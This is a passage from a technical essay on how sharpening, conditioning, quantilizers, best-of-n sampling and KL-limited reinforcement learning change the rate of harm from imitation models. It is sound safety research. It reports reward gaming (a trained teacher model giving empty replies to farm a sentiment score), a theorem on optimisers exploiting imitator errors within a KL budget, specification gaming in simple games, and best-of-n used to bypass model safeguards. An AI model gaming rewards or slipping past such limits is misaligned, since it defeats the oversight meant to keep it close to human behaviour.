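Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) lists five ways an imitator can exceed human performance. Two of them, noise and specialization, correspond to denoising and selection. A third is interpolation. Suppose x, y and z are unknown numbers. One person has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x − y + z = 4, and another has learned that x + y + z = 8 and x + y − z = 6. Neither can work out x − y − z. A model that learns from both has enough information to find that x = 5, y = 2 and z = 1, so x − y − z =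 2.

The fourth route is better priors, or assumptions that fit the world better than people's do. A model trained on astronomical records might continue a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. The wording of the prompt would matter, because a model asked where Venus will be should predict an astronomer's answer, while a model given the start of an observation log should predict the observation itself. The fifth route is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive text without being able to write one, and a model that has learned their judgements can help to search for a text they would rate highly, though that search is optimisation and no longer just imitation.

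Pooling can also make an imitator worse. In Cunningham's model, if both people write down guesses about everything, the computer learns roughly the average of their beliefs and does worse than each person on the questions that person studied.

### What sharpening does to harm

Among the 1,000 bookkeepers in the earlier example, asking for the neatest accounts raised the rate of embezzlement from 0.5% to 5%. Lowering the temperature reduces the rate if an honest entry is the most common choice at every step. At a temperature near zero, the imitator never makes the first false entry.

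A harmful habit that most bookkeepers share goes the other way. Suppose that in 99 situations out of 100, the choice is between an honest entry and a false one, which 1% of bookkeepers make. In the remaining situation a client has missed a deadline, and 60% of bookkeepers backdate the document. The formula for p_τ then gives:

| Temperature | False entry | Backdating | Harm over all situations |
|---|---|---|---|
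| 1 | 1% | 60% | 1.59% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 69% | 0.70% |
| 0.25 | 0.000001% | 84% | 0.84% |
| near 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.00% |

Sharpening first lowers the overall rate, as the rare harm disappears, and then raises it as the common harm becomes more frequent. If missed deadlines had a larger share, sharpening would raise the overall rate from the start.

A harmful act can be the most common choice even if most demonstrators avoid it. If 30% of demonstrators do the harmful thing and the other 70% split evenly among seven safe alternatives, each alternative gets only 10%. Lowering τ to 0.5 then raises the harmful act's probability from 30% to 56%, and the probability approaches 100% as τ approaches zero.

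There is a limit to the increase at each step. Let m be the probability of the most probable action. Then

p_τ(a | s) / p(a | s) = p(a | s)^(1/τ − 1) / the sum over b of p(b | s)^(1/τ) ≤ m^(1/τ − 1) / m^(1/τ) = 1/m,

so sharpening multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/m. Over a run these factors multiply. Take lorry drivers who each hour have an 80% chance of carrying on without a break, whatever they did before. About 10.7% of them drive ten hours without stopping. At τ = 0.5, 55% of the imitator's runs do so, and near zero all of them do. The increase is (1/0.8)¹⁰, or about 9.3 times, exactly what the limit allows. Carrying on for one more hour is common and fairly harmless. The danger comes from losing the less common action, the break, that kept most drivers safe.

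The most probable run may also differ from a typical one in other ways. When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen base model to sharpen the probabilities of whole answers, it ended up giving overly short answers, because shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

Experiments with voting, a close relative of low-temperature sampling, fit this picture. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with two possible answers, the majority of a large sample is right if each sampled answer is right more than half the time, and wrong if each is right less than half the time. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), taking a model's most frequent answer to safety questions improved the average score of 18 out of 20 models, all with an average accuracy above 49%. These questions test whether a model knows the safe answer, which is not quite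 the same as behaving safely. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training on majority votes strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates, whether that is refusing or giving harmful answers.

### What is left of the ceiling

A plain imitator is at best as good as its demonstrators were as a group. The lawyer and the cryptographer were right in 84% of what they wrote, and their plain imitator is right 84% of the time. But it can do better than either of them could alone.

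At a low temperature, the imitator can also beat the group's record, but mainly by choosing what the group already does most often. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not. Cunningham's strictest standard is to do better on each question than whoever is best at that question. He argues that noise reduction and specialization are not enough to meet this standard, which would take interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. The 34% on facts that no single expert knew is modest evidence that interpolation happens.

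Sharpening removes rare excellent behavior as well as rare harmful behavior. If one student in a thousand makes a brilliant argument and the others make a competent one, an imitator at low temperature will make the competent one unless someone asks for the brilliant one.

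## How conditioning changes the probability of harm

Asking for the one brilliant essay in a thousand sets aside the other 999, and with them most of the evidence that students rarely do harm. For an exact imitator, a short calculation limits how far such a request can raise the rate of harm. (A learned imitator's own errors come on top of this.)

### The bound

P(B | C) is the share of harmful runs among those that satisfy the request C. By Bayes' theorem,

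P(B | C) = P(B) · P(C | B) / P(C),

where P(C | B) is the share of harmful runs that satisfy the request. This share cannot be more than 1, so

P(B | C) ≤ P(B) / P(C).

If the demonstrators cause a harm in 1 run in 10,000, the limits are:

| Request | Highest possible rate of harm | Distance from the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| any run | 1 in 10,000 | 0 nats |
| best tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 nats |
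| best hundredth | 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats |
| best thousandth | 1 in 10 | 6.9 nats |
| best ten-thousandth | no limit | 9.2 nats |

Suppose 100 of a million runs are harmful. The best ten-thousandth is also 100 runs, and they could be the same 100, so the bound no longer excludes any probability of harm among the best runs.

For an exact imitator, conditioning weakens the guarantee by a known factor, 1/P(C), as long as the requested outcome C is more common than the harm. If C is as rare as the harm or rarer, no guarantee remains. But a harm that the demonstrators never cause still has probability zero under any request that some of their runs satisfy.

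A request that combines several criteria can select rarer runs than it seems to. If speed, accuracy and politeness are independent, only one run in 1,000 is in the best tenth for all three.

The distances in the table are KL divergences. Conditioning makes every run that satisfies C more probable by the same factor, 1/P(C), so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for all of them:

KL( P(·|C) ‖ P ) = the sum, over all runs x in C, of P(x | C) · ln( 1/P(C) ) = ln( 1/P(C) ).

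In the other order the divergence is infinite, because the demonstrators have runs that the conditioned imitator never produces.

The KL divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee than the bound. In their work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues point out that when a policy's KL divergence from a trusted policy is small, outcomes that are very unlikely under the trusted policy remain unlikely. But 2.3 nats is too large to ensure this. A policy that caused the 1-in-10,000 harm in 32% of its runs, and otherwise behaved like the demonstrators, would be only 2.3 nats away from them. Asking for the best tenth cannot raise the probability of harm that much, because it makes no run more than ten times as probable.

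### Where the harmful runs score

The bound is a worst case. Conditioning actually multiplies the rate of harm by P(C | B) / P(C), the fraction of harmful runs that satisfy the request divided by the fraction of all runs that do. For example, a courier firm might have records of a million shifts, 100 of which involved some harm, and ask for the best tenth.

Harmful shifts may score badly. If the harm is a road accident and the score is the number of parcels delivered on time, an accident usually ruins the score. If only one of the 100 harmful shifts is in the best tenth, the rate of harm falls to 1 in 100,000. Conditioning makes the imitator better and safer here, as it generally does when the harm lowers the score.

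The harm may also be unrelated to the score. A courier who sells customers' door codes to burglars delivers parcels as punctually as anyone else. About ten of the 100 harmful shifts are then in the best tenth, and the rate of harm stays at 1 in 10,000.

If the harm helps the score, conditioning on a high score makes harm more likely. When couriers save time by running red lights and sometimes hit a pedestrian without stopping, all 100 harmful shifts may be in the best tenth, which would raise the rate there to 1 in 1,000, the highest the bound allows. The embezzlers with the immaculate books, whose share rose exactly tenfold, are another example. Such an increase is likely when the harm is a shortcut to a high score, or when doing the harm and getting away with it takes skill.

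The rate of harm across all ten tenths must average 1 in 10,000. So if the best tenth reaches the bound, the other nine contain no harm, and a firm that knew this could ask for the second-best tenth instead.

The relation between harm and score can also change as the request becomes more ambitious. Suppose that ten of the 100 harmful shifts are in the best tenth, so that asking for the best tenth doesn't change the probability of harm. Those ten might all be among the 100 fastest shifts on record, because hardly anyone gets that fast without running red lights. Asking for the best ten-thousandth would then produce harm 10% of the time, a thousandfold increase. A firm that had tested only the milder request would have seen no sign of this increase.

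The firm could estimate P(C | B) from the scores of its harmful shifts if it had enough of them, but a record of 10,000 shifts would contain only about one. For the rarest harms, the firm may have only the bound to rely on.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), arrived at the same bound while looking for a way to restrain systems that optimise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's "quantilizer" takes a random action from the top fraction q of some trusted distribution, ranked by expected utility, instead of the best action it can find. This distribution might be the actions that people take, weighted by how likely they are to take them.

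Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, a q-quantilizer takes it with probability

Q(a) = D(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 if it is not.

With q = 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches zero, it comes to choose only the highest-ranked action that the demonstrators ever take. When actions tie at the threshold, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their original probabilities.

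If the "actions" are whole runs, D is the demonstrators' distribution, and q is P(C), then this is the formula for P(x | C). An exact imitator asked for the top tenth of runs by score is therefore a 0.1-quantilizer. The main difference is that Taylor ranks actions by expected utility, whereas a recorded score also reflects luck, but the bound on harm holds either way. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* starts from quantilizers instead and proposes a suitably prompted language model as a natural way to build one.

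Taylor proved that the expected cost of using a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of using the trusted distribution, for any cost that is never negative. Taylor also proved that, when designers know nothing about the hidden costs of actions, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any distribution that guarantees this bound. To guarantee it, designers cannot make any action more than 1/q times as probable as it is under the trusted distribution, because all the cost might come from that one action. Within this limit, they maximize expected utility by giving the top-ranked action the highest probability allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is what a q-quantilizer does.

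### How much to ask for

The bound multiplies the demonstrators' probability of harm by 1/q. If they cause harm in 5% of runs, asking for the best tenth could raise it to 50%. The demonstrators therefore have to be safer than the user needs the imitator to be. A user who can accept harm in 1 run in 1,000 and wants the best hundredth needs demonstrators who cause harm in at most 1 run in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 recorded runs without harm, compared with about 3,000 if the imitator isn't conditioned.

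*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to exactly the extent that it is more powerful. One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that do not imitate at all, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger problem than the loss of safety from mild filtering. This is a fair defence of quantilizers, but their safety guarantee is still weaker than that of plain imitation, which is the relevant comparison here. The essay does overstate the danger, because a more powerful quantilizer has a weaker guarantee but does not necessarily cause more harm. In the courier example, accidents ruined the couriers' scores, so conditioning on high scores made accidents less likely.

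According to MIRI, quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose ordinary decisions have side effects that nobody scores, with an average harm of 1,000 and an average benefit of 1,001, so that they do slightly more good than harm overall. Among the tenth of decisions with the highest scores, the average harm could be as high as 10,000 and the average benefit could be zero.

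Carey works out when this matters. The designer's true objective is the score plus a hidden reward that the score leaves out, and the demonstrators' average hidden reward is at least −k. There are three results:

- If the hidden reward is never positive, so that the score can only flatter an action, the guaranteed performance of a q-quantilizer is the average score of the top fraction q, minus k/q. With the right q, no other method can guarantee more.
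- If the hidden reward can be arbitrarily good but has a worst possible value, either plain imitation or simply maximising the score offers the best guarantee.
- If there is no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has any guarantee. This is the situation in the example of the side effects, where large hidden benefits can mask equally large hidden harms.

In the first case one can calculate the best q. Suppose that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that the top fraction q averages 100 − 50q, and that the demonstrators' hidden loss averages 1 point. The guarantee is then

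100 − 50q − 1/q.

This is 49 points for plain imitation, peaks at about 86 points when q is 0.14, and is slightly below zero for the best hundredth.

The calculation depends on k, which is hard to know for a rare disaster. If a disaster costs a million points and its probability is between one in a billion and one in a million, k is between 0.001 and 1, and the best q is between 0.0045 and 0.14. A designer who chooses 0.0045 when k is actually 1 has a guarantee of about −124.

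*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar trade-off for an agent that sees false rewards in some situations. Suppose there are 1,000 situations with displayed rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ten of them are false, with a true reward of 0. An agent that chooses the situation with the highest displayed reward may get nothing. If it picks at random among the 100 situations that display at least 0.9, at least 90 of them are genuine, so its true reward averages at least 0.81. Raising the threshold to 0.99 leaves about ten situations, all of which may be false.

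Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from the real objective. One was Hopper, where a simulated robot should hop forwards but the score measures how far it leans. Another was video pinball with a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that earns points indefinitely. Reinforcement learners that maximised the score did badly on the real objective in all three games, and the quantilizers did better.

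Only a quantilizer with q = 0.01 in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was one of these, although it was the only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. The guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, but Carey had to train an approximate one from limited examples, since the best hundredth of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

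### Picking the best of several attempts

A user who has a way to score runs, but no imitator trained on the scores, can draw n runs from a plain imitator and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n sampling, which developers often use with language models. It can return a harmful run only if at least one of the n draws is harmful, so

probability of harm ≤ 1 − (1 − P(B))ⁿ ≤ n · P(B).

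In best-of-n sampling, the number of draws corresponds to 1/P(C). The worst case is a score that ranks harmful outputs highest, and it is easy to set up deliberately. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, mention that people use best-of-n to get past language models' safeguards. With such a score and a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 per draw, the best of 10,000 draws is harmful 63% of the time.

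The best of ten runs and a random run from the best tenth, which is what a quantilizer picks, both have a worst-case factor of 10. But the best of ten falls outside the top tenth 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). It beats a random demonstrator run at most 91% of the time (n/(n + 1) for the best of n runs), while a run from the top tenth does so 95% of the time. This agrees with a theorem by Taylor that no method performs better than a quantilizer at the same worst-case factor.

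KL divergence gives a different impression. Beirami and colleagues prove that the divergence of best-of-n from the original distribution is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. It can be far too high. If there are only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. To win 95% of comparisons, best-of-n needs 19 draws, and the formula then gives 2.0 nats, less than the 2.3 nats for the top tenth. Yet 19 draws can make a harm almost 19 times as common, compared with ten times for the top tenth. A developer who judged the two methods by KL divergence would choose the one with the weaker guarantee against rare harms.

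Each draw also takes computing time. For a pass-or-fail criterion, an analysis in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) implies that (1/P(C)) · ln(1/δ) draws are enough to find a passing run with probability at least 1 − δ. A 99% chance of getting a run from the best hundredth takes about 460 draws, which raises the worst-case factor to 460. Drawing until a run qualifies is better, because it takes 100 draws on average and gives exactly the conditioned distribution, with its factor of 100. Prompting for the best hundredth takes only one draw, which saves computing time but doesn't improve the bound.

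When the score is only a rough guide to quality, extra draws can make the results worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used best-of-n on school mathematics problems with an imperfect model as the scorer. Accuracy first rose with the number of draws and then fell, while the scores kept rising. They measure how well the original distribution covers a better target policy by a coefficient,

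the average, over runs x from the target, of (target's probability of x) / (original probability of x).

If the target is the conditioned distribution P(·|C), the coefficient is exactly 1/P(C). For coefficients of 16 or more, there are provably cases in which every selection method falls short of the target by at least a quarter of √(coefficient × mean squared scoring error). With a coefficient of 100 and a typical scoring error of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. A rarer condition C therefore also raises the worst-case loss in quality, but only in proportion to the square root of 1/P(C).

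Selecting less strictly can limit the damage. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that draws n runs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). When λ is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when λ is large, it is close to plain imitation. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the method makes no run more than e^(1/λ) times as probable as under plain imitation, no matter how many runs it draws. With λ = 0.43, for example, that limit is about 10. In experiments in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), this softer selection also performed better than ordinary best-of-n when the scoring model was poor.

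## When the imitator is only an approximation of its demonstrators

The bound P(B)/P(C) assumes an imitator that matches the demonstrators exactly. A learned imitator also makes its own errors, and requesting a rare outcome can magnify those errors as well as the demonstrators' harms.

### How the error grows

Let P be the demonstrators' distribution and Q the imitator's. Let d be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between P(X) and Q(X) for any event X. Events can involve labels as well as behaviour, since a request asks for behaviour with a particular label. If d is 0.001, plain imitation causes any given harm at most 0.1 percentage points more often than the demonstrators do.

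After conditioning on C, the two rates of harm are P(B and C)/P(C) and Q(B and C)/Q(C). Two replacements turn the first fraction into the second:

1. Replace P(B and C) with Q(B and C). These differ by at most d, so the fraction changes by at most d/P(C).
2. Replace P(C) with Q(C). The fraction changes by Q(B | C) · |P(C) − Q(C)| / P(C), which is again at most d/P(C).

Hence

| P(B | C) − Q(B | C) | ≤ 2d / P(C).

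This bound is a standard tool in probability theory. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) proves it this way for a problem about learning logical formulas, and *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for the GHZ Game* (2020) also proves it. With d = 0.001 and P(C) = 0.01, the bound is 0.2, so an imitator that was never wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points could be wrong by up to 20 points when someone asks for the best 1%.

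The true worst case is half of that. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) lowers the factor from 2 to 3/2, and a short argument removes it altogether. If C is at least as probable under P as under Q, then for every run x in C

P(x)/P(C) − Q(x)/Q(C) ≤ ( P(x) − Q(x) ) / P(C),

and the positive differences add up to at most d/P(C). If C is more probable under Q, the same argument works with P and Q exchanged.

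An imitator can reach this limit of 0.1. Suppose 1,000 of a courier firm's 100,000 shifts are in the best hundredth, and none of these involved harm. An imitator with d = 0.001 may misplace 100 runs in every 100,000. If it replaces 100 of the 1,000 best shifts with harmful ones, a request for the best hundredth produces harm 10% of the time.

Combining this with the bound for exact imitators gives

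Q(B | C) ≤ ( P(B) + d ) / P(C).

Suppose the demonstrators cause a harm once in 10,000 runs. When the imitator is conditioned on the best hundredth of runs, the upper limit on how often it causes that harm is 1% if it imitates exactly and 11% if it only approximates the demonstrators. Nearly all of that 11% comes from the imitator's errors. When it is conditioned on the best thousandth, there is no limit. *Independent Process Approximations* states that the condition's probability must be large relative to the original approximation error. An approximate imitator may also cause a harm that the demonstrators never cause, in up to d/P(C) of its conditioned runs.

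The Hellinger distance that Foster and colleagues bound gives a similar limit. If the demonstrators never cause a harm B, then Q(B | C) ≤ D²/P(C). In the earlier example D² was at most 0.0037, so if the records include the scores, the probability of harm is at most 3.7% when conditioning on the best tenth and 37% when conditioning on the best hundredth.

These are worst cases. If the errors are spread evenly over good and bad runs, conditioning leaves the error rate at 0.1%, but a low training loss does not show whether they are spread evenly.

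### Why a low loss says little about rare labels

For behaviour that comes with labels, the divergence that training reduces splits into two parts:

KL(P‖Q) = KL between the label frequencies + the sum, over all labels c, of P(c) · KL( P(·|c) ‖ Q(·|c) ).

Each label counts toward the total divergence in proportion to how common it is. Suppose a label appears on 1% of the records, and the demonstrators never cause a certain harm. An imitator matches them perfectly, except that it causes this harm 10% of the time when given the label. The divergence for this label is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, which adds about 0.001 nats to the total. The total loss on a page of text is probably hundreds of nats, so nobody would notice the difference. The imitator also has less data to learn from, because 10,000 records contain only about 100 examples of this label.

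Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a related gap between average loss and rare successes. They measure how often a response in the data is at least N times less probable under the model than under the distribution that produced the data. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so it can be low even when a few responses have very large ratios. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the divergence kept falling while the share of these improbable responses sometimes rose. The version with the lowest divergence was not the most likely to find a correct answer in many attempts.

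Their simplest example is a biased coin. If heads comes up once in 1,000 flips on average, a record of 500 flips has a 61% chance of containing no heads. The model that best fits a record with no heads assigns heads a probability of zero, and its loss on that record is zero. This model is good for most purposes, since it is wrong about one flip in 1,000, but it is useless to a user who asks for heads, because the data don't determine what it should do in that case.

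### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrators

In their work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues consider a system that can search for the imitator's errors. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base model that imitates people. They hope that whatever is very improbable for people stays improbable for the trained model. That depends on how far the trained model is from the people, but the KL limit only restricts how far it is from the imitator.

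A trained model can stay close to a good imitator and still be far from the demonstrators. For example, if the demonstrators never take some action, the imitator and the trained model might both take it 1% of the time and otherwise match the demonstrators. The demonstrators' divergence from the imitator is then ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by log loss. The trained model's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do. That divergence is infinite however small the probability of the action is, as long as it is above zero.

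This would matter little if imitators made only random slips. Theorem 1 in the same paper gives a reason to expect errors that are more useful to an optimiser. It concerns an idealised imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis. A program of n bits starts with a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses count for more, and the weights then change as demonstrations come in. Let E be an event that has not yet happened. The proof goes as follows:

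1. For each program on the list, write a variant that behaves identically until E happens and from then on pursues a high reward.
2. The variant is longer by at most some number of bits, Δ. These describe E, the reward, a target for it and a search for a policy that reaches the target. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made the same predictions so far. No demonstration can have favoured one over the other, and the ratio of their weights is unchanged.
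4. This holds for every program. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight therefore belongs to programs that predict the pursuit of reward.
5. A policy that pursues the reward in this way makes no sequence of actions more than 2^Δ times as probable as the imitator does. Its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

The bound does not depend on the demonstrators' character. Even if they would never behave this way, a cautious predictor cannot rule it out, because it has no data on their behaviour after E. An optimiser can imitate until E happens without using any of its allowance, and then use all of it.

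More data helps only by making new events harder to describe, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For instance, the arrival of step one billion is a new event but takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

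Limiting the total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues show that, under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more probable, even if the imitation is perfect. A limit of 0.01 allows a 1% chance of a catastrophic action if that action maximises the reward. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the imitator gives zero probability.

How tight a KL limit would have to be depends on Δ, which the paper does not estimate. Twenty nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary computer text. A program that searches for good policies would hardly fit into that, so the theorem does not predict a disaster at 20 nats. But the limit covers the system's whole lifetime. An allowance of 0.01 nats per word comes to 1,000 nats over 100,000 words, or about 180 bytes, which is enough for a short program. The paper therefore recommends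 that developers consider total divergence rather than divergence per word.

Neural networks may also err in the opposite direction, by being too certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks to imitate expert control of simulated robots, including a robot hand. The networks' predictions became more certain away from the demonstrations, when they should have become less certain. Such an imitator puts its probability on one action, which may be a bad one, instead of spreading it over everything the expert might do. A KL limit then pulls the trained system towards that action. This isn't the kind of imitator Theorem 1 describes, but it is no more reliably close to the expert in new situations.

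### The teacher who stops replying

To test whether a real language model leaves this kind of opening, Cohen and colleagues generated conversations between a teacher and a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's lines. A second policy, which started from Mixtral and was trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a separate sentiment model judged the reply to be. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

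The usual penalty per token did not work well, because either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so high that the teacher learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

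With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then tended to do the same. An empty reply counts as neutral, which scores 0.5, and many empty exchanges fit into 256 tokens. The teacher even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several empty lines, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to another, so further empty replies added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of them in the same way, but it could not make every reply empty.

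GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the less optimised teacher:

| Comparison | Preferred teacher | How often |
|---|---|---|
| base model and 10 nats | base model | 84.7% |
| base model and 20 nats | base model | 88.7% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats | 82.3% |

When the researchers doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent under the 20-nat budget and stayed about as frequent under the 10-nat one. Halving the divergence per token might have been expected to make the teacher look more normal.

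A bad reward would produce bad conversations with many kinds of imitator, so the judge's preferences do not show that imperfect imitation caused them. The evidence that it did is that people probably rarely behave as the trained teacher does. If a behaviour appears in a share p of conversations, a policy that always shows it can have a KL divergence of only ln(1/p) nats from the original, so 10 nats is enough for anything found in one conversation in about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from the people Mixtral imitates. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not count such conversations.

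The paper describes its base model and training as too weak to test the theory directly. The theorem concerns strategies that are simple because they are the best ones. Silence was simple, and probably close to the best strategy for this reward, but that was not why it was simple. The paper also calls Solomonoff induction an unrealistic algorithm, but argues that if extremely careful and open-minded prediction has this flaw, we should be wary of the flaw as real systems become more careful and open-minded.

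### From optimising to asking

The paper is about optimisers and does not discuss conditioning, so what follows is an inference. Conditioning on C also moves the distribution away from the imitator, by ln(1/Q(C)) nats. A request that one in 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations would satisfy moves it 10 nats, the same as the teacher. Such a request could therefore also bring out behaviour that people never show but to which Mixtral assigns some probability.

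Suppose an imitator matches its demonstrators, except that one in 10,000 of its runs shows behaviour of this kind, and every such run satisfies the request.

| Demonstrator runs that satisfy the request | Share of the conditioned imitator's runs that are errors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| none | 100% |

The last row matters most to anyone who hopes to exceed the demonstrators by asking for more than they ever achieved. An exact imitator's response to such a request is undefined, because the condition has probability zero. An approximate imitator will still respond, but its response consists entirely of departures from what the demonstrators do. Some departures may be welcome, such as a correct conclusion from facts that no single person knew, but the demonstrators' good record is no evidence of whether a given departure is.

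Conditioning is still gentler than optimising. With a budget of 4.6 nats, an optimiser can switch entirely to one strange behaviour that makes up 1% of the imitator's runs. Requesting the best 1% of runs produces that behaviour only as often as it occurs among those runs, which also include ordinary good ones. This protection weakens as the requested performance becomes rarer and fewer ordinary runs qualify.

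### A more cautious anchor, and its costs

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to measure divergence from the pessimistic imitator described earlier, which uses the lowest probability that any of its plausible models gives. If the true model is one of them, this imitator, ν, never exceeds the demonstrator's probability for an action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any policy π

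KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖P).

Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it still cannot do anything the demonstrator never does. The paper summarises the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The same inequality would help with conditioning, although this is again an inference. If ν never makes a completed run more probable than the demonstrators do, its rate of harm under a request is at most P(B)/ν(C). This bound no longer has the error term d, but ν(C) may be much smaller than P(C), because the plausible models' probabilities are likely to differ most for exceptional runs.

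Disagreement among the models is also the main drawback of the original proposal. If they agree on little, there may be no policy within the budget, so the system has to be free to do nothing, ideally with a person available to take over. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large model. A collection of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but the proposal stops short of recommending this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the relevant hypotheses. The proposal also acknowledges that staying close to people limits how far a system can surpass them, and aims only for "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe.

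Readers on the discussion site LessWrong focused on that last limit. In a thread about the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one objected that the plan works only until someone wants something done that they could not do themselves, which calls for a more direct definition of good and bad. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward here, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replied that rewards extend further, because a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This seems right, but rewarding results regardless of the steps also lets an optimiser reach a high score in ways nobody would approve of.

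*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a method that developers can already run. It is not presented as a version of the pessimistic imitator, but it also relies on low probabilities. The method assumes that at least s of k models are safe. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. The probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability of one from the s safest models, and nobody needs to know which models those are or define the harm.

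The test used three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every picture. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned a picture with a hidden number. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, and answered all of them when allowed four. The source that hid the numbers was deliberately made easy to catch, because it gave its own picture a probability of one.

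For long texts, even two safe language models may agree so little that the method almost never gives an answer. Kalai and colleagues expect more agreement on short, constrained outputs, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas. The guarantee fails if most of the models share a fault. Models trained on much the same human text could well make the same mistake about what an extraordinary result looks like, and the method would then accept the mistake because the models agree.

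## Policies that are asked for a high score

The bounds so far hold for any form of request. For programs that play games or control robots, the request is usually the total reward that the run should earn. A model that takes such a request is called a return-conditioned policy.

### Reward as an input

Most reinforcement learning programs learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, then favour actions with high estimates. In 2019, two groups instead trained networks to take the desired reward as an input and predict the action. Srivastava and colleagues called their method "upside-down reinforcement learning", and Kumar, Peng and Levine called theirs "reward-conditioned policies". Both methods use ordinary imitation for training, treating the score as another fact about the situation.

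In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They say that in practice their method differs from earlier ones mainly in its architecture and in how many past steps the network takes as input. When they reduced the input to a single step, the network's score in the video game Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the earlier steps help the network identify which of the policies in the data is acting.

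The method has four steps:

1. For every step of every recorded run, compute the return-to-go, which is the reward still to come. A run with rewards 0, 2, 1 and 3 has returns-to-go of 6, 6, 4 and 3.
2. Write the run as a sequence of return-to-go, situation, action, return-to-go, situation, action, and so on.
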